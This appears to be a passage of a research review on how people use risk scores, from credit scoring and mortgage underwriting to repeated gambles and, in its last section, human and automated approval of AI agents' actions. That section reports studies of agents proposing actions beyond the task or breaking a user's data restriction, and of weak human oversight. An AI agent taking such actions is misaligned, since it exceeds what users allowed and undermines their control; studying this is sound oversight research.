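In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) studied how an American car lender used credit scores, which it adopted in June 2001. They compared its loans from 2000 with those from the year after the change. The lender's customers had low incomes or poor credit records, and fewer than 40% of its loans were repaid in full. It had little room to raise interest rates because it already charged almost 30% a year on average, close to the legal maximum.

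Before credit scoring, every buyer had to pay a deposit of at least $600, and dealers judged applicants informally. Afterwards, the minimum deposit depended on the score. It rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and stayed the same or fell slightly for the safest, who could also finance more expensive cars.

| | High-risk applicants | Low-risk applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bought a car | Fell by more than half, from almost one in four | Almost unchanged |
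| Average deposit | Up $309 | Up $234 |
| Cost of the car to the lender | Up $184 | Up $431 |
| Default rate among buyers | Fell from 70% to 62% | Little change |
| Profit per loan | Up $1,205 | Up $1,059 |

A larger deposit leaves the lender with less to lose. It also turns away people who can barely raise the money, and the same researchers had earlier found that these buyers default more often. The lender therefore became stricter with its riskiest applicants.

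The lender made larger loans to its safest applicants. The price of their cars rose by $1,125 and their deposits by only $234, so the average loan grew by about $890. A record of approvals and refusals would not have shown this change, because about as many of these applicants bought cars as before and their chance of default was much the same.

The study has no comparison group, and the economy slowed between the two periods. But adjusting for local unemployment and house prices did not weaken the results, and profits rose at every dealership. It is less clear whether scoring made the dealerships more alike. The 2009 version found little evidence that their profits converged, but the published article, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), reports that scoring narrowed the differences between dealerships.

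### Credit committees in Colombia

The car company's management decided how to use the scores, so its results don't show how a score affects the person who sees it. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested that effect in a randomized trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Its loan officers collect information about applicants themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch. The loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then review the application as a committee. The committee can change the size of the loan but not the interest rate. If it can't reach a decision, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the loan officer back for more information.

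The score represented the applicant's estimated probability of default, which a statistical model calculated from information already in the file. Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly divided about 1,420 applications into three groups. Committees saw no score for the first group and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, they made a provisional decision first, knowing they would see the score immediately afterwards.

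Without a score, committees reached a decision in 89% of cases. A score raised this share by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about two-fifths. Committees also spent about 46 seconds longer on each application, when the usual time was just under five minutes. They seem to have spent the extra time mainly on difficult applications, such as those for larger loans.

Committees rarely rejected anyone. They turned down 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score and between 1% and 2% of those they decided with one. The bank as a whole issued about as many loans with the score as without it, of about the same size, although Green and Chen's loan experiment with lay people might have led one to expect less lending. The trial found no clear change in defaults. The score seems to have made committees more willing to decide cases that they or a manager would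 otherwise have decided later, with much the same result, but the bank did not accept more risk.

In the third group, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before committees saw the score. After seeing it, they changed only eight of their 523 provisional decisions. In seven of those, they approved a loan they had planned to refer to the manager. They never switched between approval and rejection.

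Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by changing committees' incentives, since it contained little they didn't already know. Members may have worked harder because a supervisor could soon compare their decision with the score. Or the score may have protected them from blame if a doubtful loan went bad, as in Albright's account of Kentucky's judges. The trial can't distinguish between these motives. A simpler possibility is that people commit more readily to a decision they are allowed to revise. The three-quarters figure is uncertain because it compares an increase of 3.9 points with one of 5.2, and each has a margin of error of almost four points.

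By the third month, committees reached decisions as often without the score as with it. They had apparently learned to guess the score from the file, as the bail commissioner in Dane County thought he had, so the trial probably understated the score's effect.

To get around this, the researchers also compared the eight branches with eight similar branches without scores. Default rates, normally roughly 9.5%, were about 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, though the difference was only of borderline statistical significance. The amount of lending and the applicants' average scores did not change. If the improvement is real, the committees made better use of information they already had.

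### How one score became the standard

The Colombian committees used a score built for their own bank, but American mortgage lenders came to rely on a single commercial product, the FICO score. It runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) traces how lenders came to rely on it, using industry documents and interviews with former staff of Fair Isaac, the company that created the score.

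Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies sponsored by the US government, buy mortgages from lenders so that the lenders can make more loans. Until the mid-1990s, they controlled the quality of these mortgages through long rulebooks, which lenders interpreted so differently that one lender's "A-" loan could look much like another's "B".

In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to use FICO scores and treated 660 as a rough minimum for prime mortgages, the safest class. Fannie Mae soon did the same. Freddie Mac had found that borrowers with weak credit and scores below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those with scores above 660.

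Standard & Poor's, which rates bundles of mortgages for investors, then built the scores into its own methods and encouraged the makers of underwriting software to include them. In 1998, half of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a credit score in their underwriting data, and by 2003 nearly all of them did.

Poon argues that a tool adopted for screening people out eventually made it easier to lend to them. Under the old rules, an applicant who fell short was not prime. With a score, the lender could also see how far short the applicant fell, so applicants scoring 600 and 540 could each get a loan at a different price, and investors could compare bundles of such loans. Some lenders later used hundreds of price levels. As early as 1996, the head of the subprime lender First Franklin argued in a trade journal that pricing these loans properly brought higher margins and less risk than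 passing them off as prime.

Lenders deliberately turned a low score from a warning into an ordinary price category and charged for the extra risk. Although this resembles normalization across a whole industry, it is closer to the bank that raises its rate to 13% than to a loan officer who gradually stops worrying. Poon's history explains how scores helped to organize subprime lending, but it can't establish how much of that lending would have happened without them, because rising house prices and eager investors also encouraged it.

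Pricing mortgages by FICO score also had a weakness. The score ranks people by their chance of having some credit problem within two years, which may be as minor as one missed payment, and it ignores income and savings. It does not estimate the chance that someone will default on a particular mortgage. The share of borrowers with a score of 600 who default depends on their loans and on the economy. If a lender set prices using default rates from years of rising house prices, the risk could later grow without any change in borrowers' scores.

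### Less scrutiny above 620

Many lenders sold their mortgages to investors, which can also raise the acceptance threshold. If the bank in the worked example passes three-quarters of any loss to investors, its own loss on a default falls from $7,200 to $1,800, though the total harm stays the same, as it does when a judge is shielded from blame. Even at 8% interest, the bank's threshold rises to 300/2,100, or about 14%.

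Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for this effect at a FICO score of 620. They argued that investors preferred loans at or above that line, so lenders could sell them more easily and had less reason to check the borrowers carefully. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 should otherwise be almost identical. The researchers used data on more than a million subprime home loans that lenders sold to investors between 2001 and 2006.

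Among loans for which borrowers gave little proof of income, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often within two years than those just below, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average of about 5%, although their higher scores implied very slightly lower risk. The number of loans with full paperwork jumped similarly at a score of 600, but there was no clear difference in defaults, perhaps because lenders had less left to find out about those borrowers.

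Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked applicants less carefully above 620 but give a different reason, which is that Freddie Mac had told them to in a 1995 letter. The letter called for a basic review of applicants with scores above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review of those below 620. The underwriting software that most lenders used had the same cutoffs built in. Neither Freddie Mac nor Fannie Mae refused to buy loans below 620.

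Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to explain why such a rule makes sense and why it produces a jump in defaults. Suppose a detailed check costs 1% of the loan and catches half of the people who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. For an applicant with default risk p, the check saves p × 0.5 of the loan on average, so it is worth doing only when p is above 2%. Just on the riskier side of that line, the lender checks everyone and rejects half of the future defaulters, so about 1% of the approved borrowers default. Just on the safer side, the default rate is 2% because the lender relies on the score and skips the check.

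If easier selling caused the lax checks, the share of loans sold should jump at 620, but under the other explanation it need not. Keys and colleagues could not test this directly because their data contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman, whose data also included loans the lenders had kept, found jumps in both lending and defaults at 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, but not in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy.

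The two sides also disagree about what laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey show. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards. They took this as evidence that the ease of selling loans caused the jump. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws restricted risky lending directly and had no measurable effect on the share of loans sold.

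In a later article, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data on both sold and bank-held loans. They maintained that selling loans had weakened screening for subprime loans with little paperwork, and that both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them contributed. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out such loans, because lenders choose how much paperwork to demand, so the sample depends partly on how carefully the lender checked.

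Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about the cutoff at 620, since lenders had written instructions to check less carefully above it. Loan sales may still have contributed to poor lending in general, because a comparison at 620 can't detect carelessness that affected every score equally. Under either explanation, a slightly better score led lenders to check less closely and so to accept borrowers who were riskier than those just below the cutoff.

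### Changing the inputs to get a better score

A score can also mislead if someone has altered the information behind it. Before FICO scores arrived, American mortgage brokers earned commission on each loan and prepared the credit reports that lenders relied on. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that brokers would "cleanse" a report, manually changing entries that the mortgage worker said were wrong. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac refused to buy loans based on a new score calculated from these reports. Freddie Mac chose the FICO score partly because it came straight from the credit bureaus, where brokers couldn't change it.

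Bank employees can also manipulate a score when they enter the data themselves. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a European bank that paid loan officers by the volume of loans they made and let the score alone decide who qualified. When an applicant failed, officers sometimes changed the entries and ran the score again until the applicant passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

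Such changes let a bank accept more risk without changing its threshold. If the screen shows a risk of 9% for an applicant whose real risk is 14%, a bank with a 10% limit will approve the loan and believe it has followed its policy. If the bank later uses the altered entries to update its model, it will also train the model on false data.

Paravisini and Schoar found no sign of this in Colombia. The scores predicted default about as well during the trial as at other times, which suggests that officers were not changing what they recorded. They had less reason to, since a committee made the decision and their bonuses depended partly on whether borrowers repaid. The trial was also short. Officers at a bank that used the score for years would have more time to learn which answers improved it.

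### Insurance underwriters given the same file

Insurers also price risks instead of only accepting or refusing them. An underwriter estimates how likely a customer is to claim and how much, then sets a premium to cover the expected claims. The insurer isn't paid enough for the risk if the premium is too low, and may lose the customer if it is too high.

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test of how consistently underwriters price risk. Underwriters at one insurance company independently priced the same realistic cases. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average premium, so if one set a premium of $9,500, the other might set one of about $16,700.

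Part of that gap could arise because underwriters estimate the risk differently, and part because they require different profits for the same risk. Prices alone can't separate the two. The underwriters also didn't see a model's price, so the test can't show whether a shared figure would bring them closer together, as the calculator did for surgeons' estimates. An insurer could investigate both questions by showing the model's price to a random half of its underwriters and asking all of them for their expected claims as well as a premium.

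### When a score counts as the decision

How strongly a lender relies on a score has become a legal question in the European Union. Its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, supplied a poor score for a woman, and a lender then refused her credit. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

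On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumers whose score is too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection, because the lender might be unable to explain a score that the credit agency had calculated.

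A high rate of refusals after low scores does not by itself show that a lender relies on the scores, because the lender may have seen the same missed payments in its own records and would have refused anyway. BancaMia's committees approved or rejected nearly all their cases before seeing the score and almost never changed their decisions afterward, so even a close match between scores and decisions would not have shown that they relied on the scores. Stronger evidence would be a sharp drop in approvals just below a cut-off, or a lender that follows a score that is plainly wrong.

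In February 2025, the court ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Trade secrets don't automatically override that right, but a court or data protection authority may have to weigh them against it.

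The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a right to human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. The strength of that protection depends partly on whether the reviewer is willing to go against the score.

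## Repeated choices under a stated risk

Someone who checks every score carefully in the first week may treat the scores differently after a thousand cases, but few field studies follow the same people long enough to find out. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed their tools less over time, but the court records don't include the judges' own estimates of risk. Psychologists have studied repetition more directly, in experiments where people face the same gamble dozens or hundreds of times, often with the odds shown.

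### Why safe runs mislead

Suppose a stated risk of 2% is correct and many people each accept it 20 times. Each person has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no harm, so about two in three will see none. The rest will see at least one harm in 20 choices, a rate of 5% or more. Nobody's experience will match the stated 2%, and most people's will make it look too high. A person would have to accept the risk 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm.

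A short run of safe cases is weak evidence against a well-founded risk figure. If the 2% comes from 1,000 earlier cases, of which 20 ended in harm, another 20 safe cases lower it only to 20 in 1,020, or 1.96%. Someone who decides after 20 safe cases that the risk is close to zero has lowered their estimate too far. The loan officer in the opening section, who made a hundred loans at a supposed risk of 6% without a default, had much better reason to doubt the number.

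### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count such events as successes and so feel safer. In one experiment, participants received data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information made riskier choices.

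Research on near misses distinguishes the risk people feel from the probability they would calculate. Near misses lowered the feeling of risk without necessarily lowering the calculated probability, which makes this one of the closest experimental parallels to loosening. However, some participants may also have come to think failure less likely.

People who took more risk after an escape could have had a good reason to. Suppose a type of vehicle fails on 30% of dangerous trips, and one such vehicle has survived three of them. An ordinary vehicle would do that 34% of the time, while an unusually sturdy one with a 10% risk would do it 73% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now think the vehicle is probably a sturdy one. Taking more risk after an escape is a mistake only if the stated odds already account for the escapes, or if the escapes were pure luck.

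Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not happen came to underestimate the danger and took more risk the next time. As the title suggests, a near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it.

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports that people became slightly more careful in a computer game. In seven experiments, 841 students chose a house in one of three villages for 400 rounds. A house in the safe village earned 10 points a round. A house in either other village earned about 15 but had a 0.9% chance of being hit by a disaster, which took away hundreds of points. An on-screen panel always showed how often disasters struck each village and how many houses they hit.

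The share of students who moved house in the next round rose by 8 to 14 percentage points after a disaster hit neighbouring houses but not their own, and by 45 to 53 points after a direct hit. Moving did not always reduce the risk, because students could move to another house in the same village. After their first direct hit, 70% moved, but only about 27% went to the safe village. Of the 681 students hit at least once during the game, 261 were hit three times or more, so they must have stayed in the risky villages or gone back to them.

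Students saw the neighbouring houses turn black moments before they chose again, while Dillon and Tinsley's participants read about near misses in a paragraph. This may explain why the results differ, but the tasks differed in many other ways that could also explain it.

The game's payoffs also make it possible to calculate an acceptance threshold. For half of the rounds a disaster cost about 541 points, which puts the threshold at 0.9% for someone who cares only about average winnings, exactly the risk that students faced. For the other half it cost about 819 points, and the threshold was 0.6%. Students put 59% of their choices in the risky villages when disasters were cheaper and 48% when they cost more. They had noticed the larger loss, but nearly half of their choices still accepted a risk that cost them points on average. (The stakes were small, with a typical bonus of about $2.50.)

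Liang and colleagues suggest that the panel may have reassured students that disasters were rare and brought them back sooner. The experiments can't test this because every student saw the panel, and nobody asked the students to estimate the risk themselves.

### Written odds against experience

Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, concluded that people neglect written odds when they can also see the results of their choices, whether the odds are simple or complicated.

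In *The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control*, Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2017) repeated the task with 104 students in Portugal. Students chose between a certain 3 points and a gamble, which was an 80% chance of 4 points in one problem and a 5% chance of 64 in the other. Some students saw only the odds and made a single choice, which the computer played 100 times. Others chose 100 times and saw the result of each choice, either with or without the odds on the screen.

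Students who had both the odds and the results chose much like those who had only the results, as in the original study. In the 80% problem, they chose differently from students who had only the odds. Viúdez and colleagues suspected that people ignore odds because they find them hard to use, so they gave some students the average winnings as well. This made no difference in the 80% problem, and the results from the other problem were inconclusive.

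However, a person who ignores accurate odds and a person who uses them may end up making the same choices, because the outcomes contain the same information. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, make this objection and tested it by putting false odds on the screen. They recruited 172 Americans online, most of whom chose 100 times between 2 certain points and a gamble that paid 5 points or nothing. Participants knew that the frequencies they experienced might differ from the label. By the last 20 choices, the share who took the gamble was:

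| Actual chance of winning | No label | Accurate label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 80% (label said 20%) |
| 20% | 16% | 21% | 31% (label said 80%) |

Experience clearly mattered more than the label. Few people would have gambled if they had simply believed a label of 20%, yet 80% of choices went to the gamble. But the false label still shifted choices by 10 to 15 percentage points after 80 rounds of evidence against it. In a follow-up with 6 points at stake, the false label had no effect by the end when the true chance of winning was 80%, because the gamble was so clearly better.

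These shifts probably came from beliefs about the odds, since the label changed nothing else. Wins were also frequent enough for anyone to see their true rate within a few dozen rounds. When a risk is 1 in 1,000, people have far less chance to learn from experience whether the stated figure is right.

### A warning after fifty safe choices

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested a risk of the same size. Students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Half of the students read a warning stating this probability before they began. The rest read it after 50 rounds, along with a sentence saying it had been true from the start.

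In the second experiment, with 67 participants, everyone could see what both buttons paid in each round. The researchers excluded the few people who saw the $15 loss, so the two groups they compared had the same information by the halfway point. In the remaining 50 rounds, people warned at the start chose the risky button 53% of the time, and people warned late chose it 80% of the time. In a third experiment, the researchers kept any loss hidden until the end, so they could include all 46 participants. The shares were 46% for people warned at the start and 71% for people warned late.

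Pressing the risky button was defensible. Compared with the safe button, it gained 3 cents or lost $15.10, so it paid more on average as long as the chance of losing was below about 1 in 500. The stated risk was half that. But most people don't want this gamble when they see all the payoffs and odds in writing. Another 50 participants, who decided in advance how to play 100 rounds, chose the risky button for only about a quarter of them. The early warning kept people's choices closer to that preference.

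Barron and colleagues found that habit explained most of the gap just after the late warning, because people tended to repeat their recent choices. The effect of those first 50 choices soon faded. Over the whole second half, 70% to 90% of the gap came from a lasting difference in how willing the two groups were to press the risky button.

The researchers did not ask participants to estimate the risk, so this apparent difference in tolerance might have arisen because some participants disbelieved the warning after 50 safe rounds. They would have been wrong to do so, since a true risk of 1 in 1,000 produces 50 safe rounds 95% of the time.

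In a fourth experiment, 60 people spent the first 50 rounds watching outcomes without choosing. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even people warned at the start still chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to work best when people have to make decisions with it in mind. This comparison across experiments is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the experiments.

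In three later experiments with 1,037 participants, reported in *Better early than never*, written odds influenced choices more when people saw them before gaining experience than after. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2021), in *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, also found that the amount of earlier experience affects how people use written odds. This matters for risk tools because agencies usually give them to staff who have made the same decisions for years.

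Prescription records show a similar pattern. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest type of warning for cisapride, a digestive drug with about 5 million users. According to figures that Barron and colleagues cite, use then fell 17% among first-time users and rose 2% among repeat users. But repeat users knew the drug helped them, which raises G, and that it had not yet harmed them, which is some evidence they were at lower risk. They could reasonably have responded less to the warning even if experience had not made them complacent.

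Precautions can also lapse when nobody has stated a probability. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel chose a radio with a removable front panel to deter thieves. Within two weeks, most had stopped removing the panel. They may have come to feel that their radio would not be stolen, or decided that preventing theft was not worth the small daily nuisance.

### Risk-taking before any outcome

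Repeated gambles can also make people more willing to take risks for a reason unrelated to safe experience. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) ran seven experiments with 540 people, who chose between gambles with stated probabilities. Participants saw the results in some blocks of ten choices but not in others.

In one experiment, people were told at the start of each block whether they would see results. Feedback doubled the odds that they chose the riskier option. The difference appeared on the first choice, before anyone had seen a result, so it could not have come from learning about the risk. This is better evidence of a change in risk tolerance than the experiments on warnings provide.

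The researchers suggest that people who see only the result of the option they choose may gamble out of curiosity, while those who see both results may gamble to avoid the regret of watching a missed win. A loan officer is in the first position, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It is unclear whether curiosity has any influence when real money or someone's safety is at stake.

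Nasioulas and colleagues also found that people were less likely to repeat a gamble after it had paid off, especially if wins were rare. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck has to even out. A person who reasoned this way about a rare harm would grow more nervous the longer they went without an accident, because one would seem due. But the experiments mostly involved gains with probabilities of 10%, 50% or 90%, so they are a poor guide to harms with a probability of 1% or 2%.

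### When threats become rare

People can also become stricter as the dangers they see become less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked participants to sort long series of items. Participants began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to object to innocent research requests when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

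It is less clear whether other laboratories would find the same. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a site where researchers propose studies to repeat, lists the work as a candidate for replication that still needs collaborators.

Many studies of visual search have found the opposite. People looking for something rare, such as a weapon in a scanned bag, become less willing to say that an unclear item is the target, so they miss the target more often (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). In an experiment with dashboard-camera videos, viewers missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did.

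None of these experiments on rare targets showed people a probability, and a percentage may be easier to judge consistently than a face. An officer who has written down "refuse above 5%" can check each case against that limit, but an officer without a limit has to judge whether 4% is high, and that judgment may depend on the other figures they saw that week.

Suppose the officer sees risks from 1% to 10% in January and refuses any case at 6% or more. By December almost every figure is below 4%, and none of the accepted cases has ended in harm. If safe experience has made the officer complacent, the officer may now accept a rare 7% case. If the officer's standard has shifted as it did for Levari's participants, the officer will start to see even a 4% case as dangerous and refuse it. If the officer has started to miss high figures, as the viewers missed hazards, the officer will accept the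 7% case without noticing the number.

The records would show the same approval for a complacent officer and an inattentive one. A researcher could tell them apart by asking the officer, immediately after the approval, what figure was on the screen and how likely the harm seemed.

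## AI assistants and agents that state the risk of what they propose

A bail score rates a defendant, and the judge decides what to do. AI software built on a language model, a program that generates text, can also propose the action, and an AI *agent* can carry it out, for instance by sending an email or deleting files. Many agents ask the user's permission first, and the request is a natural place to state a risk. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the estimate of harm shown with an agent's proposal to see whether people approve it more or less often. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with answers that may be wrong and studies of how people respond to permission requests.

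### The chance of error and the chance of harm

Most experiments on AI advice vary how confident the system seems in its answer, which is different from the risk of acting on it. Suppose an agent proposes a command to free up disk space and is 95% sure it will work. If one in ten failures deletes something the user needs and the rest just leave the disk full, the risk of harm is 0.5%.

If approving saves two minutes (G) and the lost files would take eight hours to replace (L), the acceptance threshold is 2/482, or about 0.4%, and the user should refuse. If a backup cuts the loss to 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 2/22, or about 9%, and the user should approve. In interviews and a follow-up survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care whether an action can be undone.

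### Answers that may be wrong

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell when a language model is right. The researchers recruited 301 Americans online, gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

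When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the models had higher confidence in the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher estimate only about 59% or 60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them spot mistakes. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate.

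Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who thinks an answer has only a 40% chance of being right should still choose it if every alternative seems less likely to be right. Sacks's surgeons may have been in a similar position when they compared operating with waiting.

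Verbal warnings are also imprecise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research in which people attached very different numbers to the same words, although they interpreted a few phrases, including "likely" and "very unlikely", more consistently.

Expressing uncertainty can make people more or less likely to accept an AI's answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged wording made users accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. When the marks applied to parts of the reasoning, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have assumed that anything unmarked was sound. If so, the marks changed what they believed about the answer rather than how much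 risk they would accept.

### What a permission request shows

In Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, a permission request shows the tool that the agent wants to use and the details of the proposed action, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. With Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026), released in May, requests to run typed commands gained an experimental risk badge and a one-sentence AI-generated explanation. The badge has three levels:

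- "Safe" (green) is for commands that only read files or print output.
- "Caution" (orange) covers changes to the project, installing software and sending data over the network.
- "Review carefully" (red) is for actions that may be hard or impossible to undo.

These levels depend mostly on the type of action. A red badge means that a mistake could do serious harm, so it mainly reflects L, whereas a bail score estimates p. Deleting an old folder at the user's request could get a red badge even though it is very unlikely to go wrong. Other scores mix the two. A rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives the same score to actions that will probably do mild harm and actions that might do severe harm.

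An approval request can be hard to judge without an explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would break a restriction set by its user. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoices.

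| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

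Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organizing them could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each version. The researchers deliberately left out any verdict on whether a request was allowed, so the experiment doesn't show what a risk label would do.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, and notes that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people can reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as preferring to do the job another way.

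If most requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond it. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed about 94% of the required ones and 40% of the others, or 73% overall. If only one action in 100 had gone beyond the task, the same people would have approved about 94% of all actions while being just as careful.

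An automated reviewer can have an even higher approval rate, which fatigue can't explain. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff report that a separate AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives from Codex, the company's coding agent.

To detect whether users' approval standards loosen over time, researchers would need to get an independent rating of each request's danger and check whether users became more likely to approve equally dangerous requests. They would also need users' own estimates of the danger, in case users had learned that the agent was reliable.

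### Dangerous commands among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

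The low refusal rate is much better evidence of poor scrutiny than the 97% approval rate, because the command's danger was known. It is weaker evidence of loosening. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so some may have read the command and decided that it couldn't damage anything they cared about. Others may not have read it. The fall during a session may also partly reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get through more. Anthropic published the results while announcing that it was replacing manual approval with its AI reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome.

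Asking testers about the command right after they approved it would help show whether they weren't paying attention or were willing to accept the risk. To test the effect of a stated risk, researchers could also randomly vary the percentage shown beside the same command and see whether people who perceived the same risk became more willing to approve it.

Many users give permission in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Someone who gives permission in advance accepts risks they haven't seen, but may still consider each one as serious as before. In the threshold formula, avoiding constant interruptions counts as a gain, so it raises G.

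Fewer requests do not necessarily lead to more careful decisions. Yan also asked 35 people to set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of those that went beyond the task. That figure excludes actions their "never" rules had already blocked. Even with those included, 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead, compared with 40% for people who decided on each action individually. Perhaps the rule-setters assumed that their rules had already dealt with the worst cases. Yan recruited some of them separately, so the groups were not fully randomized.

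### Code reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

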